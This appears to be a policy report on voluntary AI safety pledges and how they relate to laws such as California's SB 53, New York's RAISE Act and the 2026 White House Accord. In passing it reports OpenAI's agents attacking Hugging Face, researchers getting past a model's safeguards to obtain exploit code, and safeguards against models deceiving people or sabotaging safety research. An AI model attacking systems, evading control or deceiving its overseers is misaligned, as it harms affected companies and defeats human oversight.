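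In the simple model, signing removes the threat of legislation. AI companies got no such assurance in 2023, when the White House said it would keep pursuing legislation, so signing only reduced the threat. If the law would cost a developer 100 and signing cuts its chance of passing from 20% to 15%, the developer should spend no more than 5 on the pledge, rather than the 20 it could justify if signing removed the threat.

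A White House may not be able to offer much more than this. *Regulatory commitment to negotiated agreements* (2017) compares environmental agreements in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and France, and concludes that they are carried out when regulators can credibly commit to their aims. Credible commitment is harder in political systems that divide power among many bodies. A president who promises not to propose a law can't make the same promise for Congress, California or the European Union.

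The simple model also assumes that the company keeps its word. But once a bill has died, a company has less reason to keep an unenforceable promise, a problem Glachant (2004) examines in *Voluntary agreements under endogenous legislative threats and imperfect enforcement*. For the pledge to hold, the company must expect that if it quits, legislators will notice and try again to pass a law.

The probability that a law passes also depends on lobbying, by companies against it and by campaigners for it. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* models that contest and finds that a voluntary agreement still emerges, and that it makes society better off than the threatened law would. This result depends on a regulator that bargains for the public good.

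Free-riding is a further complication, because there are several AI developers. If Congress would drop a bill once most of the industry had signed a pledge, each developer would prefer that the others sign and comply while it stayed out. Segerson and Miceli found that this can make an agreement less likely. According to Dawson and Segerson (2003), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, an agreement can survive even if some companies free-ride, as long as each participant believes the agreement would collapse without it. The AI industry has so few leading developers that this belief might well be correct, because it would be hard to tell Congress that the industry was regulating itself if Google or OpenAI had refused to sign.

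#### Evidence on threats

Research on pollution gives the model some support. Boston College's *Evaluating the role of voluntary programs vs. the threat of environmental regulation* summarises a study in which voluntary commitments had little effect on emissions, while the threat of regulation reduced them significantly. Segerson's later review, *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (2018), notes that several scholars think voluntary approaches work best alongside a strong threat of regulation.

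But fear of a law can't explain every pledge. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* points to programmes that American companies joined without any strong threat of regulation, and concludes that the companies must have had other motives. The same is probably true of some AI companies. The 2026 accord came from an administration that had spent much of the previous year trying to remove burdens on AI developers, although several of those developers had by then had embarrassing security incidents.

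### When a pledge gets in the way of a law

The model also implies that a company may sign a pledge because it makes a law less likely. The environmental policy magazine Resources (2007) observed that critics of voluntary programmes, including some environmental advocates, often see them as an obstacle to stricter mandatory ones.

The earlier numbers show when these critics would be right. Without a pledge, a 20% chance of a law worth 100 units of safety gives the public 20 units on average. Suppose companies sign a weak pledge worth 5 units and legislators lose interest, cutting the chance of the law to 5%. The average then falls to about 10 units. If the chance of the law had stayed at 20%, the same pledge would have raised the average to 24. In this example, the pledge does harm if it cuts the chance of the law by more than about four percentage points.

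In Segerson and Miceli's model, the regulator never accepts a pledge that is worse than waiting for legislation, but real governments might. A White House that wants an announcement this month may care little about what Congress would have done in two years, and the officials who negotiate a pledge may not notice how much it reduces the pressure for a law. It is also very hard to tell afterwards whether a pledge delayed legislation, because nobody can observe what the legislature would have done without it. The laws in California and the European Union show only that the AI pledges didn't stop every law.

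Sometimes delay is the purpose. Shaffer and Pollack argue that scholars have focused too much on how soft law leads to hard law or fills in its details, and have neglected cases in which governments use one to undermine the other. In their main example, the United States challenged the European Union's restrictions on genetically modified food under the WTO's binding rules. The EU and its allies then pressed for softer texts elsewhere, including in the body that sets international food standards, hoping to influence how the WTO's judges read the binding rules.

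Shaffer and Pollack expect soft and hard law to conflict when powerful governments disagree about rules that would benefit some of them and harm others, and when they can choose between several forums. When powerful governments broadly agree, soft and hard law are more likely to support each other. Governments can discuss AI rules in many forums, and Washington and Brussels disagree about how strict those rules should be. An American official who opposed a state law could cite the White House Accord as proof that the state needn't act, and a European official could cite the Paris Call in favour of tougher rules. Campaigners for the state law could also quote the accord's promise of outside audits to show that companies already regard audits as reasonable.

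### Responsible Care

The best-known test of a pledge without sanctions comes from the chemical industry. In December 1984, gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme in response (Vidovic and Khanna, 2011). The industry's main trade association made participation a condition of membership, and members promised to follow principles and codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution. For the first decade or so, they didn't have to let outside auditors check their compliance.

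In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, a study comparing members of the programme with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used a federal database to which American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and allowed for each factory's size and sector.

Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and by some measures more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to keep effective without explicit sanctions, because some companies will benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

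One objection is that the companies that joined were different to begin with. Perhaps their factories were older and harder to clean up, and would have done even worse outside the programme. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to correct for this using data from 1988 to 2001, and found that members' plants produced about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants whose owners had not joined. This weakens the objection, though no statistical correction can remove it entirely. The trade association seems to have recognised a weakness in the programme, because in the 2000s it began to require certification by outside auditors.

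These findings are a good reason to doubt that AI companies will keep a promise just because they have all made it in public. Like the chemical companies after Bhopal, AI developers share a reputation, and one company's accident can bring regulation on all of them. That shared interest wasn't enough to make Responsible Care work in its early years. The White House Accord includes an outside auditor, which the early programme lacked, so the findings apply less to the accord than to the 2023 commitments.

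But we can't estimate the size of the problem in AI from King and Lenox's study. They examined a programme that the chemical industry ran for itself, with well over a hundred members, many of them unknown to the public. A few famous AI developers that made promises to a president will find it harder to escape notice. King and Lenox could also compare members with a large group of non-members, whereas nearly every leading Western AI developer has signed something.

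The biggest difference is in the data. King and Lenox could check the voluntary programme only because a law Congress passed after Bhopal required members and non-members alike to report their emissions every year. There is no comparable public record of how often AI models behave dangerously or how well developers protect them. Wang and colleagues also had no non-signatories for comparison and no scores from before the pledges, so their 53% average can't show whether signing made any difference.

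## Which AI pledges have become binding law?

A pledge's influence is easier to trace in law than in company conduct, because legislators publish their drafts and often explain their reasons. The clearest example of a pledge becoming law is the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework. California has required this of the largest developers since January 2026, and New York will do so from 1 January 2027. But more demanding promises, such as holding back a dangerous model, have mostly stayed voluntary, and neither Congress nor the British Parliament has passed a general law on frontier models.

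Similar wording doesn't prove that a pledge influenced a law, because officials in two places may worry about the same danger and consult the same researchers. The evidence is stronger if the law's drafters mentioned the pledge, or at least the practice it promised.

| Promise | Similar rule | Evidence of influence | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models and protecting weights (White House, 2023) | Biden's executive order | Strong, because the White House said the order built on the commitments | Revoked in January 2025 |
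| Publishing a safety framework (Seoul) | EU code of practice | Moderate, because the drafters had to consider international approaches | In use, though signing is optional |
| Publishing a safety framework (Seoul) | California's SB 53 | Moderate, because legislators cited voluntary frameworks but not Seoul | In force |
| Publishing a safety framework (Seoul) | New York's RAISE Act | Moderate, for the same reason | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
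| Reporting on each major release (White House, 2023) | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Weak, because only the contents are similar | As above |
| Not deploying a model above a risk threshold (Seoul) | EU code of practice | Weak to moderate | In use, though signing is optional |
| Hiring an outside auditor (2026 White House Accord) | Illinois's audit law | None, because the law came first | Enacted |

### The 2023 executive order

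President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, about three months after the first companies accepted the White House commitments. The White House said the order built on earlier work, including the work that led 15 companies to make voluntary commitments.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry. It applied to any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). The company had to tell the Commerce Department about its training plans, its protections for the model's weights, and the model's results in red-team tests.

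The order required less than the companies had promised in July. They had committed to publish reports on their models, but the order required them to report only to the government. It also didn't expressly require companies to run tests, though they had to hand over the results of any relevant ones. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it hadn't finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

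State laws in California and New York both define a frontier model as one trained with computing power "greater than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations". This wording comes from the revoked federal order, and the definition helps determine which companies the states regulate.

### From Seoul to Brussels

The European Union can't have taken the AI Act's basic duties from the Seoul commitments. The European Parliament approved the Act in March 2024, and the member states gave final approval on 21 May, the same day the companies accepted the commitments.

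Any influence the Seoul commitments had is in the code of practice, which experts drafted over the following year. The Act required the AI Office to take "international approaches" into account when it arranged the code, and the Seoul commitments were the most obvious one. The code's wording is also close to that of the commitments. A company that signs the code's safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework that defines levels of risk, explains its safeguards, and says how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. It also agrees to go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. That condition is the closest any of these legal regimes comes to the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model above a risk threshold, although the company still writes its own criteria.

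At Seoul, companies promised to publish their frameworks. Under the code, however, a company gives its full framework to the AI Office and publishes a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The public may learn less as a result, but the AI Office sees the full framework and can demand more information.

### How SB 53 makes a company's own words enforceable

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. In the statute's opening findings, legislators wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks as an industry best practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or sufficiently (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025)). The findings do not mention the Seoul or White House commitments.

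There is good evidence that voluntary frameworks influenced SB 53, but not that the Seoul commitments did. Before the summit, some developers had frameworks, and State Senator Scott Wiener had introduced SB 1047, a February 2024 bill that would have required developers to write and follow safety protocols. The summit probably helped mainly by persuading more companies to publish frameworks, which made it easier for legislators to call the practice normal.

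SB 53's main requirements apply to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model above the 10²⁶ threshold, or started to, and that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting affiliates. Such a company must:

1. write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it sets risk thresholds, secures unreleased weights, uses outside evaluators and handles several other matters;
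2. publish a report no later than the release of each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part;
3. report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days; and
4. make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, how it manages that risk, or whether it is following its framework.

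"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

SB 53 sets almost no safety standards of its own. A company must publish a framework that describes how it defines its thresholds, but it can set them at any level. The company is then legally required to follow the framework.

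Suppose a developer writes in its framework that outside experts will test every new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, then releases one that no outsider has tested. Under Section 5, the FTC would have to show that the company had misled consumers about something they cared about. California's attorney general would only have to show that the company hadn't followed its framework. Falsely claiming to have followed it could be a separate violation.

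#### The good-faith exception

The ban on false statements doesn't apply if the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances. An honest but careless claim could therefore still break the law. A marketing team that relied on an engineer's plausible mistake about which model the experts had tested might be safe, but its honesty would be no defence under Section 5.

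But the exception covers only statements. If the framework required the test and nobody ran it, the company still failed to follow its framework, even if the marketing team's statements were honest.

A company can also change its framework. If the change is material, the company has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. A company might drop a test, release the model the next day and publish the change three weeks later, arguing that it had followed the framework in force at the time of release. It couldn't easily hide the dropped test, because the report it publishes on release must summarise the steps it took to meet the framework's requirements.

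#### What the statute adds to the pledges and leaves out

SB 53 requires a report on release day, which closes the gap that helped Google defend its late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company might still try to call a release experimental, because sharing a model with outsiders mainly so they can develop or evaluate it doesn't count as a release under the law. That would be difficult to argue for a model offered to the general public.

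The statute could also make other pledges binding indirectly. A framework must describe how the company incorporates international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". If a company states in its framework that it follows the Seoul commitments, the attorney general could argue that breaking one of them also violates the framework.

SB 53 doesn't include the most demanding Seoul promise, which was to hold back a dangerous model. A company must describe how it reviews its safeguards before deployment, but it has to hold back a dangerous model only if its own framework requires that.

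#### Who enforces it

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and can't exceed $1 million per violation. An earlier version allowed $10 million, according to a California Legislature analysis, and amendments also added the good-faith exception. The penalty applies only to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, so a single maximum fine is always less than 0.2% of the previous year's revenue. The attorney general could allege several violations, but the statute doesn't explain how to count them. Smaller frontier developers must also avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but they don't face this penalty.

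### Did OpenAI break SB 53?

Within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that the model was the first OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its safety framework. The Midas Project argued that this rating triggered a requirement for special safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them in place before the release.

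OpenAI replied that the framework requires those safeguards only when high cyber risk comes with long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work independently for extended periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex hadn't shown this ability. The company also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, disagreed that the wording was ambiguous.

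The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy, because a less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. It relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement.

A judge in this case would have to interpret a company's policy document almost as if it were a statute. If OpenAI's reading was wrong but reasonable, the good-faith exception could protect its public statements that it had complied, but it wouldn't excuse a failure to follow the framework. It is also unclear who should benefit from an ambiguity. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but may interpret an unclear penal law in favour of the accused, and a safety framework under SB 53 resembles both in some ways.

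The office of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Bonta was then building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). No public case under SB 53 over GPT-5.3-Codex is known to have followed.

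#### SB 53 and the Hugging Face attack

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, California said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Under the statute, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Legislators had amended the bill to limit some categories of incident to those that cause harm. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

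Bonta opened a formal investigation into the attack and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, the day the company signed the White House Accord (California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). The first page of his November complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute rather than SB 53, although the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies, which sounds like an SB 53 violation.

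Bonta may have had practical reasons for relying on those laws. SB 53 requires frameworks to address only catastrophic risks, and the attack fell far short of the threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The statute also provides for fines but not for an order to change how a company tests its models, and he wants such an order.

### New York's RAISE Act

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. New York largely followed it. New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators amend it, saying it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*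 (2026) describes them as aligning the Act with California's law.

The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, contains nearly the same finding about voluntary frameworks. It also has the same duty to publish and follow one, the same ban on false statements and the same good-faith exception. There are a few differences:

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the framework describes | How the company "approaches" each topic | "In detail" how it "handles" each topic |
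| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, then $3 million |
| Power to write further rules | Limited | Broad, for a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No |

The new office's power to write rules could matter most in the long run. The office can consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so New York could ask for more detail without passing another law. The state's attorney general can sue for the penalties in the table, but the Act creates no right for private plaintiffs to do so.

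Both states also let federal guidance become binding in an unusual way. A state agency can designate a federal document on incident reporting as a substitute for the state's rules, even if the document is only guidance. A developer that opts to follow the document but fails to comply with it violates state law. The law firm Davis Polk noted that no suitable federal standard existed when Hochul signed the amendments.

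#### Two bans on deployment

The bill New York legislators passed in June 2025 went beyond disclosure. It would have banned large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul's amendments removed the ban and cut both fines by 90%. Newsom had vetoed a similar ban in California's SB 1047 in September 2024.

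Legislatures in two states voted for a ban close to what the companies had promised at Seoul, but with the limit on acceptable risk set by law rather than by the company. Both governors rejected the ban, but each later signed a law about publishing frameworks.

### Audits

Beier and MacCarthy (2026) report in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* that by late July 2026 Illinois had enacted the first American law to require annual third-party audits of large AI models, with support from OpenAI and Anthropic. They also describe the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by a House Republican and a House Democrat that would also require audits.

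The White House Accord, the newest American pledge, came two months after the Illinois law. Its most concrete part, the promise of an outside auditor, resembles that law. The 2023 commitments might have influenced Illinois because they promised testing by independent experts, but testing a model is different from auditing how a company manages risk.

### The British promise

Britain is the clearest case of a government that promised to turn voluntary commitments into law and didn't. Labour's manifesto for the July 2024 election promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After Labour won, the King's Speech, which sets out a government's legislative plans, repeated the aim in vaguer terms. That November the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give the AI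 Safety Institute more independence from ministers.

The government then postponed the bill, reportedly in part because it wanted to stay close to the Trump administration. By June 2025 ministers were planning a broader bill that would also deal with copyright, which added a delay of at least a year. No such law is known to have passed. The institute, which ministers renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, still depends on companies' cooperation for access to their models.

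The voluntary agreements may have made it easier for the government to delay legislation. Kyle had said that they were working well, which weakened the case for replacing them urgently, and companies were sharing enough models for ministers to avoid an embarrassing public refusal. Opposition in Parliament is unlikely to explain the delay, because Labour had a majority of more than 150 seats.

### The accord and the bills before Congress

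On the day six companies signed the White House Accord, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made government review of frontier models mandatory. The timing suggests a connection, but Congress had also failed to pass a general law on frontier models in the years before the accord.

The debate that week was partly about whether the accord made new rules unnecessary. *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026) reports David Sacks's argument that existing security laws would punish companies that neglected the problem, and safety advocates' reply that those laws apply only after the damage is done. Representative Ro Khanna welcomed the outside auditors but wanted them to report to a federal agency instead of the companies' leaders.

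The administration has since made the accord more specific. On 3 December the White House said the six companies had agreed to set up their internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

The standards could let auditors measure a control against something other than the company's intentions. The timing is a little odd, because companies have to hire the auditors a month before the standards are due. The deadlines are still voluntary, although a missed deadline would be much easier to prove than a failure to have "robust" controls.

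Members of Congress have proposed giving the government much more power over developers. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, described three major proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* in December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would give the regulator these powers, including the power to block a model, without setting binding federal safety standards.
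- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for what their models do unintentionally. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

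None of the three bills has become law. If one does, it will be hard to describe as a pledge written into statute, because every major pledge since 2023 lets the company decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and these bills would let the government overrule that decision.

### Do pledges lead to law or replace it?

The American and European laws on safety frameworks fit the view that pledges lead to law. Legislators in California and New York pointed to practices that companies had already adopted voluntarily, then made them compulsory because some companies were carrying them out badly. This is roughly the path Abbott and Snidal described when they called soft law a way station to harder rules.

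But the commitments that became law were mostly the easy ones. A developer that already publishes a safety framework and a model card needs to change little to comply with SB 53. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law's minimum requirement is "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. The law does make an important change, because a company that abandons its plan can now be fined, but it doesn't require the company to adopt a better plan.

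The other view, that pledges replace law, fits the governments that asked for them. The White House and the British government brokered most of the important pledges, and neither country has a national law on frontier models. California, New York and Illinois have legislated without having brokered any of these pledges. South Korea is an exception. It co-hosted the Seoul summit and that December passed a general AI law with safety duties for the most powerful models, although its legislators had been debating AI bills for years.

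This pattern doesn't prove that the pledges prevented national laws. A government may ask for a pledge because it can't pass a law, which probably explains why the White House sought pledges in 2023, when Republicans controlled the House. It doesn't explain why Britain did, since its government had the votes to pass a law. Most likely, a pledge relieves some of the pressure to legislate on the government that obtained it, while giving other legislatures an example of what companies say they can do.

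Accidents may matter more than either effect. OpenAI had already accepted every major pledge, but it asked California to strengthen SB 53 only after its models had attacked another company. The accord's deadlines will soon give better evidence of whether a pledge can replace a law. If the companies hire their auditors on time and the sponsors of the three bills lose interest, critics of voluntary commitments will have a much stronger case.

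## Why do companies sign, and would stronger enforcement make them promise less?

Companies sign pledges partly because refusing could hurt them, even when no law requires a signature. In June 2026 every American developer watched the government force Anthropic's newest models offline, then bring them back after the company made some promises. But once a company decides to sign, the risk of being sued gives it a reason to prefer vague wording. Evidence from Europe, privacy law and climate pledges suggests that enforcement makes some companies say less and others more careful to keep their word.

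### Pressure without a statute

President Trump nearly abandoned the first of the 2026 measures. In May the White House invited the leaders of five AI companies to watch him sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, then cancelled the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already on flights. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) report in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that David Sacks had called the president that morning. Sacks reportedly relayed an industry worry that voluntary review of new models could become a licensing system.

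Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. It asks developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier plan, before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are covered, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form, but also as the administration's first direct involvement in evaluating frontier models before release.

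Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order included foreigners inside the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Commerce's letter also raised the possibility of criminal charges (PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*). Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

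The government and Anthropic gave different accounts of the danger. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia might deploy the models (Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report in which Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards and, in one case, obtained code that exploited a software flaw. Anthropic found that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration.

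Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June. In his letter, Lutnick listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments".

That clause may make these the most enforceable AI promises made to the US government, even though they are vaguer than many of the 2023 White House commitments and no statute requires them. The official who received them can again cut off foreign users' access to Anthropic's models if he thinks the company has broken them, without having to prove deception in court. Spencer Fane points out that the letter gives no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal, and that the specific terms remain undisclosed. Anthropic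 published its own, more detailed list, which includes early government access to major models and computing power for joint research, but it's unclear how closely the two lists match.

The government was gentler with OpenAI. On 26 June the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the government requested this limit and that the company had told it about the partners' participation. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) described stricter terms, with the government approving each customer and limiting the launch to around 20. OpenAI accepted this as the best route to a wider release, but said it shouldn't become "the long-term default". The government cleared a broad launch less than two weeks later.

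In July, CNBC reported that both companies would need the government to approve which partners get early access to their cybersecurity models. A White House official replied that the government doesn't approve releases and that participation is voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. The administration finished its framework for testing models by early August but did not publish it. By then, Senate Democrats were complaining about unclear rules (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance*).

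#### Is this licensing?

Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, published by the legal analysis site Lawfare. He made the same argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, the liberal think tank where he works. He thinks that although no single step amounts to licensing, the steps together do, because the government now influences what standards a model must meet, who gets it first and when the public can use it.

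This criticism doesn't come only from a political opponent. A senior AI executive told Politico much the same thing, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). The label is slightly misleading, though, because it makes the system sound more orderly than it is. Applicants for a driving licence know what the test covers and can retake it, whereas Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes case-by-case interventions with few published standards. Heath (2026), in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, argues that the June order relies on broad executive discretion and avoids ordinary rulemaking. The usual checks inside the government may not apply either. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, said that letters like the one to Anthropic don't necessarily go through the interagency process used for licences (S&P Global).

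The order's disclaimer is consistent with all of this because it says only that one section of the order creates no power to license models. Lutnick used a power that Congress granted in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted something similar before Trump signed the order. They supported the voluntary process and warned that if it were cancelled, the government would get access through back channels, on terms that changed from case to case. On this view, the trouble in June came from having too few settled rules. The administration's critics and the companies it might license seem to agree on this point. Anthropic asked for strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer, and the Center for American Progress wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on a model as long as the government discloses them and courts can review them.

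Taking part is still voluntary in the sense that no law requires it, but a company can no longer refuse without worrying. A policy adviser to several developers told Politico they were "walking on eggshells", and companies feared that pushing too hard for clarity could bring export controls on them. Six companies signed the White House Accord three months later. There is no public evidence that anyone threatened them over it, and they had other reasons to sign, but an executive deciding whether to decline would surely have remembered what happened in June.

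Pressure to sign would be a poor defence for a company that broke its promise. If a customer pays for a chatbot because its maker falsely claims to follow the accord, the customer is misled whether the maker signed willingly or not.

### When does persuasion become coercion?

The First Amendment limits how officials can pressure a company, but mostly when they are trying to control speech. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead, holding that an official can criticise a group and urge others to avoid it but can't use state power to punish or suppress its views.

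The Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) lists four factors that courts consider: the official's wording and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences. The Supreme Court treated these as guideposts rather than a strict test.

If a Commerce official told a developer that it would lose its export licences unless it signed the next accord, all four factors could point towards coercion. The developer would still have to connect the threat with speech, and running a safety test or delaying a launch is mostly conduct. It might have a stronger argument against being forced to sign, because the 2026 accord begins with a statement of what the companies believe, and the government generally can't force people to profess a belief. The developer would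 have no case if the official merely invited it to a ceremony and praised those who came.

Anthropic has already made a related argument in court against the Pentagon. It signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, then sought assurances that nobody would use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, and when talks failed, it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two legal powers. In March 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, paused the government's measures and called them "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation" (Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*). She noted that the Pentagon could simply have stopped using Claude.

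The courts have since split, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). A San Francisco judge ruled one designation unlawful in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1 on 25 September. The majority thought the department had enough grounds to see a national security risk. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) attributes the designation to the contract terms Anthropic refused, not to anything it said. If other courts accept that distinction, *Vullo* will give much more protection to a company that criticises the government's AI policy than to one that rejects the government's terms.

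### The signing decision

A simple way to think about a company's choice is that it will sign if:

benefit of signing > chance of breach × chance of enforcement × cost of enforcement

The benefit includes good publicity, customers' trust, better relations with officials and a lower risk of legislation, the threat that economists such as Segerson and Miceli emphasise. The chance of enforcement is the chance that somebody successfully takes action after a breach. The cost includes legal fees, fines, refunds and embarrassment.

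The company can usually influence the wording as well. The table compares two pledges using invented figures, in millions of dollars, purely for illustration.

| | Specific pledge | Vague pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Outside experts will test every major model before release" | "We will prioritise responsible testing" |
| Benefit | 10 | 6 |
| Chance of breach | 20% | 5% |
| Cost if enforced | 100 | 100 |
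| Weak enforcement: chance | 5% | 1% |
| Weak enforcement: benefit minus expected cost | 9 | 5.95 |
| Strong enforcement: chance | 30% | 5% |
| Strong enforcement: benefit minus expected cost | 4 | 5.75 |

When enforcement is weak, the company prefers the specific pledge because it brings more credit at little risk. Strong enforcement raises the expected cost of that pledge from 1 to 6, so the company switches to the vague one. It would still accept the specific pledge if that were the only one on offer. But if the chance of enforcement rose to 60%, the expected cost would be 12, and the company would rather say nothing.

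Deception law applies only to companies that make claims, so a company can avoid liability under it by saying nothing. A developer that promises outside testing and skips it for one model therefore faces more risk under that law than a rival that promises nothing and has never tested anything.

#### What the example leaves out

A company can also respond to stronger enforcement by doing more to keep its promise. Suppose it could spend 2 on a compliance team that would cut the chance of breach from 20% to 5%. Under weak enforcement, the team would save only 0.75 in expected costs, so the company wouldn't hire it. Under strong enforcement, the team would cut expected costs from 6 to 1.5. The specific pledge would then be worth 6.5 after paying for the team, more than the vague one, so the company would hire the team and choose the specific pledge.

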